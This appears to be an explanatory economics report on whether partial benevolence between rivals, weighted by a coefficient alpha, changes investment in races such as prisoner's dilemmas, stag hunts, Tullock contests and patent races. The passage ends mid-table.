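# Whether partly benevolent motives change competitive investment when nothing enforces restraint

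## The question and the terms it needs

Competitive investment is money, labour or time that an actor spends to get ahead of a rival. Examples include a drug company's research budget, a government's weapons programme and an AI developer's spending on computing power. The people who decide on such investments often say both that they want to win and that they care about others. Economists have modelled that mixture of motives since the nineteenth century.

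Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same new technology, and whichever finishes first will have most of the market. Each decides how much to invest, and each says it cares about the public as well as its profits. No law limits what they spend, and no court would hold either of them to its word. If both mean what they say, does either invest a different amount than it would if it cared only about profit?

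### Partial benevolence

An actor is partly benevolent if it maximises its own payoff plus some fraction of the payoff of others. For an actor *i*:

u_i = own payoff + α × others' payoff

The weight α (alpha) ranges from 0, where the actor is purely self-interested, to 1, where it values others' payoffs as much as its own. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses this form for a two-player game. The payoffs on the right-hand side are material, such as profits, so if A cares about B, it gives weight to B's profits but not to B's feelings about A.

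Suppose a project would earn A 4 million and cost other people 10 million. If A gives that harm a weight of α = 0.3, it counts the harm as 3 million and goes ahead. At α = 0.5, it counts the harm as 5 million and drops the project. The threshold is 0.4. This calculation would settle A's decision if A had no rival, but in a race the value of the project to A also depends on what B does, and B is in the same position. A weight large enough to change a lone company's decision may therefore not change A's.

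The idea goes back at least to the economist Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*. He described an agent between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian, for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction", and he called that fraction a coefficient of effective sympathy. He thought people had it only in their calmer moments, already in domestic dealings and perhaps some day in political ones. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, points out that biologists use the same weighted sum for relatives, with a weight of 0.5 for a full sibling and 0.25 for a half-sibling.

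Formulas for the weight vary. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), a player maximises (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times social welfare. If social welfare is the sum of all payoffs, including the player's own, this is the same as the formula above, because the two weights on the player's own payoff add up to one. The formulas differ when the second term excludes the player's own payoff. Milchtaich's general version puts a weight r on any "social payoff", such as the supply of a public good, and 1 − r on the player's own payoff. If the social payoff excludes the player's own, an r of 0.2 is equivalent to an α of 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8).

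### Motives that resemble it

The CORE Econ textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses "social preferences" for every case in which a person's utility depends on what happens to other people. Putting a fixed weight on other people's payoffs is one of many such cases, and some prosocial motives do not depend on those payoffs at all.

A company may hold back out of duty, or because its founders want to think well of themselves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, modelled donors who give partly for the "warm glow" of giving, and mentioned guilt and social pressure as other possible reasons. These motives differ from partial benevolence when somebody else will act anyway. Suppose that if A refused to sell a harmful product, B would sell exactly as many units in its place. Refusing would leave the victims no better off, so concern for them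 gives A no reason to refuse, but a sense of duty gives A as much reason as before.

Dislike of inequality is a different motive from altruism. Collins, in *Distribution*, explains a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt in which people dislike having either less or more than others. Somebody with those tastes may accept a loss to pull a richer rival down. Somebody with a positive α towards the rival would not, because they would also count the rival's loss as a reason against it. Collins's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Rejecting a low offer hurts both players, so altruism cannot explain it, but dislike of inequality may.

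An actor with mixed motives is different from a mixed population of actors. Ten companies that all have an α of 0.5 are as benevolent on average as five at 1 and five at 0, but the two groups may not behave alike. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) deals with populations of altruists and selfish players. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, let the weight vary from person to person. In his model, the weight also depends on how kind a player believes the opponent to be, and each player's weight is private, so the others have to guess it.

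### Rivals, customers and outsiders

"Others" in the formula can mean at least three groups of people, and A's investment affects them differently. When A spends more, its rival B becomes less likely to win. A's customers may get a better product, or get it sooner. Outsiders, who neither sell the technology nor buy it, may have to live with a danger that the race creates, such as a serious accident. The same additional million can therefore hurt the rival, please the customers and endanger everybody else. A full description of A's motives needs a separate weight for each group:

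u_A = A's payoff + α_rival × B's payoff + α_customers × customers' benefit + α_outsiders × outsiders' benefit

The last benefit is negative if the race harms outsiders on balance.

In a two-player model such as Hashidate's, the weight can only fall on the rival. A company that professes to care about the public presumably means customers and outsiders, and it may want its rival to fail. Edgeworth had already noticed that someone who wanted the greatest total happiness might decide that the best way to get it was to drop all benevolence towards competitors. Milchtaich's general formula allows for benevolence that excludes the rival, because the weight can apply to any quantity that the players' actions determine. A finding about benevolence between rivals does not necessarily carry over to benevolence towards the public, even at the same α.

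### Three games

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. The standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. John Nash defined it in 1950 (Holt and Roth, 2004, *The Nash equilibrium*). An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and a game can have more than one.

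A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives A's payoffs in two games. B's payoffs are symmetric.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 5 | 2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0), and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs as most of the literature does: T for the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker" who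 cooperates alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

If T falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt. A now does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone, so it would like to hold back if B does. If B races, A still prefers to race. Both companies holding back is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both racing, so A's decision depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the strict version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, also allows cases in which the hare hunter does slightly better when the other goes after the stag, because there is less competition for hares. The table above is such a case. He sees in the game a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and a question of trust.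 Writers on AI competition disagree about which of the two games describes it.

The table shows material payoffs. A partly benevolent A also values B's payoff, weighted by α, so each of A's entries becomes A's material payoff plus α times B's. If A holds back while B races, A's entry is S + αT, or 0 + 5α in the prisoner's dilemma above. If A races while B holds back, it is T + αS. If both do the same thing, it is A's material payoff times (1 + α). Hashidate builds his altruistic version of the prisoner's dilemma this way, with a separate α for each player.

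Unlike either game, a contest can represent how much each side invests. Each side chooses an amount to spend and cannot get it back, whether it wins or loses. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes the economist Gordon Tullock's model as arguably the most popular winner-take-all model. In its simplest form, a side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort of all sides. Its expected payoff, as *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) sets it out, is the value of the prize times the chance of winning, minus the cost of the effort.

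Suppose the prize is worth 100, A spends 10 and B spends 30. A has a one in four chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 25 − 10 = 15, and B's is 75 − 30 = 45. If A raises its spending to 30, its chance rises to one half and its expected payoff to 20, while B's expected payoff falls to 20. A gains 5 and B loses 25. If A's α towards B were exactly 0.2, A would be indifferent to making the change, since 0.2 × 25 = 5. This calculation holds B's spending fixed, but B can respond. In an equilibrium, both companies spend amounts that neither wants to change.

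### What "without enforcement" means

Enforcement means a regulator, a court or a binding contract that penalises an actor for breaking a commitment. Without it, A can announce a ceiling on its research budget and later exceed it without being fined or sued. A clause in a company's charter counts as enforcement if someone can take the company to court over it and win, but a safety policy that the company can rewrite whenever it likes does not.

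Game theorists call a game "non-cooperative" when the players cannot make binding agreements. The players need not be hostile, and they may still cooperate. Edgeworth drew a similar distinction in stronger language, classing acts that affect others without their consent as "war" and acts with the consent of those affected as "contract". One of his examples of war was a dealer lowering his price without consulting his rival. An investment race with no agreement behind it is also war in this sense, even if the participants wish each other well.

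Companies still face a good deal of pressure without enforcement, and all of it counts as part of the game. B may match A's spending, or relax when A relaxes. Customers, employees and investors can leave a company that breaks its word. Companies that meet repeatedly can also reward or punish each other's earlier moves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as the feature that distinguishes repeated prisoner's dilemmas from single ones.

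It also affects a company with an α of 0, so restraint alone is weak evidence of benevolence. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect every time. Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. By the same reasoning, a company that holds back today may be protecting next year's profits. Isolating the effect of benevolence requires comparing what A does at a positive α with what A would do at an α of 0, against the same rival and with the same reputation to lose.

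### One company's investment and the whole race

Suppose A and B each invest 30, and A cuts its investment to 20 out of concern for outsiders. If B sees an opening and raises its investment to 45, total investment rises from 60 to 65. If B takes the cut as a reason to relax and also drops to 20, the total falls to 40. A's investment falls by 10 in both cases, so looking only at A doesn't show whether the total rose or fell. The response to expect from B depends on the game and on B's own motives.

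Total danger need not rise and fall with total investment. It might depend on how fast the leader goes, or on how careless the least careful company is. A company can also reduce danger without spending less, by moving money from development to testing. In the example, if B is less careful than A, its extra 15 may do more harm than A prevented by investing 10 less.

It also matters whose α changes. Milchtaich compares groups in which every member has the same α, which is a different case from one conscientious company among indifferent rivals. He judges the result by material payoffs rather than α-weighted ones. This is the right choice, because raising α can raise every player's α-weighted payoff, u_i, even if nobody acts differently.

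## Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas when benevolence is known

Companies A and B again each choose whether to hold back or race, and each knows the other's α. A holds back if α times what B gains from A's restraint is at least as large as what A loses. The thresholds and numerical games below were calculated from this rule for this report and are not published results.

### Two thresholds

If B holds back, A gets R by holding back too and T by racing, so restraint costs A the difference, T − R. It also raises B's payoff from S to R. A therefore holds back if

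α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

This is the matching threshold, the weight at which A will match a rival's restraint.

If B races, A gets S by holding back and P by racing, so restraint costs A P − S. It raises B's payoff from P to T. A holds back if

α ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

This is the unilateral threshold, the weight at which A will hold back even though B doesn't.

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when both companies reach the matching threshold. Mutual racing is an equilibrium when both are below the unilateral threshold. If both conditions hold, the game has both equilibria. For a company above both thresholds, holding back is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other company does.

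Take two prisoner's dilemmas. In one, T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The other is the game from the previous section, with 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both companies have an α of 0.5, A's α-weighted payoffs are:

| A's choice | B's choice | Game with 4, 3, 2, 0 | Game with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hold back | Race | 2 | 2.5 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 5 |
| Race | Race | 3 | 1.5 |

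In the game with 4, 3, 2 and 0, the matching threshold is 1/3 and the unilateral threshold is 1. An α of 0.5 is between them, so A prefers to hold back if B does (4.5 against 4) and to race if B races (3 against 2). The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 4.5p + 2(1 − p) and racing is worth 4p + 3(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/3, which is A's belief threshold, the lowest probability of cooperation by the other side at which A prefers to cooperate. Two companies with an α of 0.5 would therefore race if each thought the other only 60% likely to hold back.

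In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the matching threshold is 2/3 and the unilateral threshold is 1/4. An α of 0.5 lies between them and makes this a game of chicken, in which each player's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. A prefers to race if B holds back (5 against 4.5) and to hold back if B races (2.5 against 1.5). Mutual restraint is still unstable. If neither company randomises, one races and the other holds back in equilibrium, with material payoffs of 5 and 0, and each would rather be the one that races. In another equilibrium, each holds back with a probability of 2/3, so both race one time in nine.

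The effect of a middling α on a prisoner's dilemma depends on which incentive to race is larger. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses "greed" for the case in which T is larger than R and "fear" for the case in which P is larger than S. Every prisoner's dilemma has both, but their sizes, T − R and P − S, can differ. Greed is 1 and fear is 2 in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, while greed is 2 and fear is 1 in the game with 5, 3, 1 and 0. A middling α turns the game into a stag hunt if fear is larger and into chicken if greed is larger. If they are equal, the two thresholds coincide, and the game goes directly from mutual racing to mutual restraint as α rises.

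An α of 0.2 is below all of these thresholds, so both companies race in both games, as they would at 0, even though each gives the other's payoff some weight. But an increase from 0.3 to 0.35 makes mutual restraint possible in the game with 4, 3, 2 and 0. Whether a small increase in benevolence changes the outcome may therefore depend on how close α already is to a threshold.

Reaching the matching threshold is not enough to make A hold back, though. At an α of exactly 1/3, A would hold back only if it were certain that B would too. At 0.4, it would have to think B's restraint about 86% likely, and at 0.6, 50% likely.

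Suppose only A is benevolent, with an α of 0.5, and B has an α of 0. B races in either game, whatever A does. In the game with 4, 3, 2 and 0, A also races, just as it would if it were selfish, because its α is below the unilateral threshold of 1. In the game with 5, 3, 1 and 0, A's α is above the unilateral threshold of 1/4, so it holds back and gets 0 while B gets 5. Only one company races instead of two, and their combined payoff rises from 2 to 5, but A is materially worse off than if it were selfish. Whether outsiders benefit depends on how much danger a single racer creates.

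### A stag hunt that benevolence cannot settle

The stag hunt story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. As Skyrms recounts in *The Stag Hunt*, Rousseau thought everyone in a deer hunt would understand the need to stay at his post, but a hunter would still leave it if a hare came within reach.

Take the strict version of the game, and suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hare is always worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. This is a game with R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0. A selfish hunter prefers the stag if 4p ≥ 3, so the belief threshold is 0.75. For a hunter with weight α, the stag is worth 4(1 + α) if the other hunts it too and 3α if the other takes a hare. The hare is worth 3 if the other goes after the stag and 3(1 + α) if both take hares. Setting the expected values equal gives

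p = 3 / (4(1 + α))

At an α of 0.5, the belief threshold is 0.5. The hunter will now take the risk on an even chance.

However, both hunting hares remains an equilibrium at every α, including 1. If B hunts a hare, B gets 3 whatever A does, so A would lose a hare by switching to the stag without helping B. Concern for B makes A more willing to risk hunting the stag when B might join in, but it gives A no reason to hunt the stag alone.

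This would be different if A's restraint helped a rival that didn't reciprocate. In the previous section's stag hunt, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a company that races alone does better than one that races against a rival. Holding back therefore does B some good even if B races. The belief threshold in that game falls faster:

| α of both players | Hare always worth 3 | Previous section's stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma with 4, 3, 2, 0 |
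|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | none: always races |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | none: always races |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the players will reach. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for selecting one. One is payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for every player, as hunting the stag is here. The other is risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. These correspond to the two considerations, mutual benefit and risk, that Skyrms (2003), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, finds in Rousseau's story.

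In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players make the choice that would be better for A if B were equally likely to choose either option. The stag is therefore risk-dominant when the belief threshold is below 0.5, and the hare when it is above 0.5. With a hare always worth 3, the switch happens at α = 0.5.

Comparing the losses from a mistake gives the same result. In α-weighted terms, a hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses 1 + 4α, where the 4α reflects the 4 that the other hunter loses. A hunter who abandons a joint hare hunt loses 3. When α is 0, the loss from leaving the stag is smaller, at 1. The two losses are equal when α is 0.5, and above that the loss from leaving the stag is larger.

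Risk dominance matters most when players have no history to go by. Two hunters who have hunted hares every day for years, and expect each other to do so tomorrow, have no reason to change at an α of 0.6 or even 0.9. Companies already in a race may be in the same position.

If only one hunter is benevolent, his belief threshold falls and the other's stays at 0.75. Suppose A has an α of 0.5, B has an α of 0, and each thinks the other is 60% likely to hunt the stag. A hunts the stag, B takes a hare, and A gets nothing. For unequal players, the stag is risk-dominant if their belief thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.25. Raising A's α to 1 would only lower the sum to 1.125, so one hunter's benevolence can't make the stag risk-dominant if the other is purely selfish. If A's α is 1, B's has to be above 0.2 for the stag to be risk-dominant.

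A's benevolence could still affect B indirectly. If B knows A's α, it may become more confident that A will hunt the stag, and that confidence could rise above 0.75. Real competitors, however, have to guess each other's motives.

### How much benevolence a game requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, calculate the weight needed in a much wider range of games. They add *a* times social welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, to each player's payoff. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest *a* at which some Nash equilibrium has the highest social welfare of any outcome. A low level means a little concern for the total is enough to make such an outcome an equilibrium.

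Because social welfare includes the player's own payoff, a player in their model maximises (1 + *a*) times its own payoff plus *a* times the others'. Dividing by 1 + *a* gives the weight used here:

α = a / (1 + a)

A selfishness level of 1 is therefore an α of 0.5, and an infinite level is an α of 1.

To find the level, Apt and Schäfer take each profitable deviation from the best outcome and divide the deviator's gain by the loss in social welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a company that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4. The level is 1/2, so α is 1/3. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2 and α is 2/3. These values of α are the matching thresholds found above.

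Adding players can raise or lower the α needed for cooperation. In Apt and Schäfer's n-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives every other player b. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which converts to an α of c/(b(n − 1)). With b = 2 and c = 1, two players need an α of 0.5, but five need only 0.125, because each act of cooperation helps four people instead of one. In their public goods game, players put money into a common fund, which is multiplied by m and divided equally among them. The selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), which converts to an α of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With m = 2, four players need an α of 0.33 and ten need 0.44, because the benefit of each contribution is split among more people and less of it returns to the contributor.

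If a competing company's restraint protects every outsider in full, as preventing a large accident would, the small weight it places on each outsider could add up to a strong motive. But if restraint produces a fixed benefit that outsiders divide among themselves, having more outsiders doesn't strengthen the motive.

Another of Apt and Schäfer's examples is a shared facility whose users split its cost equally. Suppose A and B share a testing laboratory that costs 10, and A could use its own for 2. Leaving would save A 3 and cost B 5, so A stays only if its α is at least 0.6. By their formula, the required weight grows with the ratio of the expensive facility's cost to the cheap one's. No benevolence is required if the cheap facility costs at least half as much as the expensive one.

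They find no finite level for three standard models of competition. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices, and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, each user takes part of a shared resource, and its value to everyone falls as total use rises.

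All three have a continuous range of choices, which makes very small deviations possible. Suppose two Cournot firms are producing the quantities that maximise their joint profit, and one of them expands slightly. Joint profit barely changes, so the expanding firm gains almost as much as the other loses. With any α below 1, a small enough expansion is still worthwhile.

An infinite level means only that no α below 1 makes the best outcome exactly stable, so benevolence can still have an effect. Suppose the Cournot price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Each firm's equilibrium output, calculated for this report, is then 1/(3 + α). Total output is 0.67 at an α of 0, 0.57 at 0.5 and 0.5 at 1, so it falls gradually as α rises, with no threshold. In Bertrand competition, by contrast, any α below 1 leaves the price at cost. At any shared price above cost, a firm that undercuts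 very slightly takes the rival's half of the profit, and with an α below 1 it values that gain more than the rival's loss.

Threshold effects therefore occur only when a decision is all or nothing, such as whether to release a product or join an agreement. A research budget is usually adjustable, and the Cournot case suggests that even a low α might change it slightly.

In these models, the "best" outcome is the one that is best for the players. Apt and Schäfer note that the price at the Cournot optimum is higher than in equilibrium, so the firms' benevolence towards each other comes at their customers' expense. A firm that gave weight to customers' welfare instead would want to produce more.

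The selfishness level requires only one equilibrium to be optimal, even if others are not. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so every stag hunt has a level of 0. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal but found that the level was then often infinite. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B remains an equilibrium at any weight, for the same reason that hare-hunting does.

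*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test, in which cooperation has to be a dominant strategy. In a game with two choices, α must therefore exceed both the matching and the unilateral threshold. Players sign contracts to keep a share s of their own rewards and divide the rest among the others. Such a contract would be a form of enforcement, but it creates the same incentives as caring about the others with an α of (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. For cooperation to be dominant, players can keep at most 3/4 of their rewards, which corresponds to an α of 1/3. The paper's stag hunt requires an α of 1/2. Since a finite weight is enough, hunting the stag alone must do the other player some good, unlike in the game where a hare is always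 worth 3.

Willis and colleagues also point out that repeating such a game a fixed number of times doesn't change the required weight. In the last round, players have no later rounds to influence, so they act as they would in a single game. Knowing this, they have no reason to act differently in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

### Games played over time

Real investment races involve many decisions, and each changes the situation for the next. Game theorists model this as a Markov game, in which the players' actions determine both their immediate rewards and the next state of the world. Such games are usually too complicated for anyone to calculate a threshold directly.

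Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it by experiment instead, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained seven computer programs to collect apples in a simulated world called Commons Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left and a patch that is stripped bare never recovers. The researchers first trained the programs selfishly, which led them to destroy the patches. They then increased the share of rewards that the programs exchanged, to find the point at which cooperation returned.

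Converted to α, their estimate is between 0.33 and 0.4. The programs collected an average of 208 apples over five training runs at an α of about 0.2, 295 at 0.33, and 540 at 0.4, so most of the improvement came between 0.33 and 0.4. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river, the estimate is higher, between 0.4 and 0.5, but the improvement was more gradual, from about 3,650 apples at 0.33 to 4,170 at 0.4 and 4,610 at 0.5.

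Willis and colleagues also did runs starting with programs that had never encountered others. These programs learned to cooperate at weights slightly below the estimated thresholds, though more slowly. The thresholds are for getting a group that already behaves selfishly to cooperate, and a group without that history may need a lower weight. With only five runs per setting, the exact boundaries are uncertain.

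*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* instead measures welfare by the logarithms of payoffs. Doubling a low payoff then counts as much as doubling a high one, so leaving another player with almost nothing becomes a serious harm. The threshold becomes log(T/R)/log(R/S). With T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, the ordinary threshold is 0.67 and the logarithmic one is 0.29. The amount of benevolence a game requires therefore depends on what the benevolent player thinks is good for others, as well as on how much weight it gives them.

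The paper extends this objective to Markov games and tests several weights in a version of Clean Up. With the more stable of its two training methods, groups with an α of 0.7 collected the most apples by the end of training, groups at 0.2 collected fewer, and groups at 1 collected the fewest. The poor result at 1 probably reflects a problem with learning rather than with incentives, because a program has trouble learning which of its own actions helped when its reward depends heavily on what six others do. These runs are weaker evidence about the required weight than the 2025 estimates, since the paper doesn't calculate a threshold for Clean Up or prove that its training methods converge to an equilibrium.

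## Contests and research races between partly benevolent rivals

In the lottery contest described earlier, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. This model can show the effect of α on how much a company spends, not just on whether it races.

### How benevolence shrinks the prize

Suppose A spends x_A and B spends x_B on a prize worth V. A's expected material payoff is

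V × x_A / (x_A + x_B) − x_A

If A gives B's payoff a weight of α, a higher chance of winning is worth less to A, because B loses exactly the chance that A gains. A also cares about B's costs, but it can't control them, so they don't affect its choice. A therefore behaves like a selfish company competing for a prize of (1 − α)V instead of V (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023, *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*).

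One more unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by x_B/(x_A + x_B)². A keeps spending until the value of that increase equals the cost of the unit:

(1 − α)V × x_B / (x_A + x_B)² = 1

If both companies have the same α, they spend the same amount, x, and the condition becomes (1 − α)V/(4x) = 1. Each therefore spends

x = (1 − α)V / 4

Two selfish rivals each spend V/4, and at an α of 0.5 they each spend V/8. Even a small α reduces spending, with an α of 0.1 cutting it by 10%, whereas in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma α must reach a threshold before it changes what the players do.

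Milchtaich and Zahojay show that α also lowers both companies' spending when one has higher costs than the other, provided they share the same α. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, effort falls by a smaller percentage than spending. For example, if an effort of x costs x², an α of 0.5 halves spending but reduces effort by 29%.

### When only one side is benevolent

We calculated the one-sided case for this report from the same conditions, with V = 100. Suppose A has an α of 0.5 and B is selfish. A's condition is 50x_B/(x_A + x_B)² = 1 and B's is 100x_A/(x_A + x_B)² = 1. Together they imply that A spends half as much as B. Substituting that into either condition gives 11.1 for A and 22.2 for B. The table compares this result with other combinations, including a negative α, which represents envy.

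| A's α | B's α | A spends | B spends | Total spending | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 1/3 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 1/2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 9.4 | 28.1 | 37.5 | 1/4 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 1/2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A's benevolence lowers total spending by a third, and B spends less too, even though it is selfish. Compared with the selfish contest, A loses 2.8 and B gains 19.4. With a smaller α of 0.2, A's payoff falls only from 25 to 24.7, while total spending still falls from 50 to 44.4.

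Competition need not drive out altruists in this game, because each type does better than the other when it is rare. Against an envious rival, an altruist gets 15.6 and an envious player gets 12.5. Against an altruist, an envious player gets 46.9 and another altruist gets 37.5. Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, finds that a particular mixture of the two types is evolutionarily stable in a population that contains only them.

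These results depend on A caring about its rival. If both companies instead care only about outsiders, with a weight of 0.5, and each unit of spending causes outsiders 0.5 of harm, then each company counts a unit as costing 1.25 and spends 20. If they care about customers with the same weight, and each unit does customers 0.5 of good, a unit counts as costing only 0.75 and each company spends 33.3. The same degree of benevolence can therefore lower or raise investment, depending on who it is for and how the spending affects them.

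### Whether the rival fills the gap

Investments are strategic complements if a company wants to invest more when its rival invests more, and strategic substitutes if it wants to invest less. So when one company holds back, its rival also holds back if investments are complements, but fills some of the gap if they are substitutes.

In the lottery contest, a rival may respond to a spending cut by spending either less or more. With a prize of 100, a selfish B's best reply is to spend 21 if A spends 9, 25 if A spends 25, and 21 again if A spends 49. B spends the most in an even race, because it can win cheaply if A is far behind, and catching up costs too much if A is far ahead. So B spends less when A cuts its spending from an even start, but spends more when A cuts its spending while ahead, because B then has a better chance of winning.

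Suppose A can carry out research at half of B's cost. If both are selfish, A's effort is 44.4 and B's is 22.2. If A's α rises to 0.5, A's effort falls to 25 and B's rises to 25. B's increase offsets only about a seventh of A's reduction, so total effort falls from 66.7 to 50.

B replaces more of A's reduction in the Cournot market from the previous section, where each firm chooses how much to produce, than in the contest. When both firms are selfish, each produces 0.33. If only A has an α of 0.5, A's output falls to 0.20 and B's rises to 0.40, so B replaces half of the reduction. A's profit falls from 0.11 to 0.08, a much larger proportional loss than in the contest.

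In neither model does B replace everything that A gives up, so the total falls in both.

### Shareholders who own the competition

Real firms can give weight to a rival's profits for reasons other than kindness. If the same investment funds own shares in two competitors, those funds have reason to prefer that neither takes profits from the other. Economists call this overlapping ownership, a term that also covers firms holding shares in each other. In the usual model, a manager maximises the firm's own profit plus λ (lambda) times its rivals' profits. This is the same formula as for partial benevolence, with λ replacing the letter used for the weight. Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, calls λ Edgeworth's coefficient of effective sympathy.

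The size of λ depends on who owns the shares and who controls the firm. Suppose one investor owns 80% of A and 20% of B, and another owns 20% of A and 80% of B. If each investor controls only the firm where it has the larger stake, A's manager gives B's profit a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If both investors influence A in proportion to their shares, the weight is 0.47.

Vives reports that the average λ for the 1,500 largest American firms rose from about 0.35 in 1985 to about 0.70 in 2015. Economists calculated these weights from shareholdings, assuming that influence is proportional to ownership, and did not measure how managers behave. Studies of airlines and banks found that common ownership weakens competition, but other economists have disputed them.

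López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, analyze how λ affects research. In their model, n identical firms choose how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers their production costs. A fraction β of each firm's research, called the spillover, also benefits every rival, for example because rivals copy it.

A higher λ has two opposite effects. It makes each firm produce less, to keep the price up for everyone, and a firm that produces less gains less from a lower cost per unit. This discourages research. But a firm that cares about its rivals' profits also values the help that its research gives them, which encourages research. If the price falls in a straight line as output rises, the encouragement is stronger when

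β > 1 / (1 + n)

The threshold for β is 1/3 with two firms and 1/6 with five. In an example with two firms, the price falls by one for each additional unit of total output, and each firm pays 2x² to reduce its unit cost by x. By this report's calculation from López and Vives's conditions, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers each firm's research effort by 15% when there are no spillovers (β = 0), has no effect when β is 1/3, and raises effort by 24% when β is 0.8.

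López and Vives cite estimates of spillovers that average 0.4 to 0.5 but vary widely between industries. At those averages, a higher λ would increase research in their straight-line case. Customers may still lose. In the two-firm example with a β of 0.8, research rises but output falls by 11%, so the price goes up. Customers gain only if spillovers are high enough, and research effective enough, for output to rise too. For some other demand curves, a higher λ reduces research however large the spillovers are.

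An owner's financial interest is also more reliable than a manager's good intentions, because shareholders can reward or replace the manager. The model therefore predicts what firms do once they give weight to rivals' profits, but it doesn't show that firms claiming goodwill give those profits any weight.

### A public firm in a patent race

Spending in a lottery contest only determines who gets the prize. In a patent race, it also brings the discovery forward, so someone who cares about everyone's welfare would still want some spending.

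In *Regulating Innovative Activity*, Delbono and Denicolò (1991) consider a race in which the winner takes everything and rivals learn nothing from each other's research. Two private firms invest too much, because they duplicate each other's efforts. If a public firm replaces one of them, both firms invest less. The discovery comes later on average, but social welfare is higher.

A private firm counts the patent's full value as its gain, even if the rival would soon have made the same discovery. A firm that maximises welfare counts only the benefit of having the discovery sooner, minus the cost of the research. In the following example, which was worked out for this report and is not from their paper, the patent is worth 100 million, the interest rate is 10%, and a firm pays 500h² million a year for a discovery rate of h per year.

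| Firms in the race | Discovery rate of A | Discovery rate of B | Average wait |
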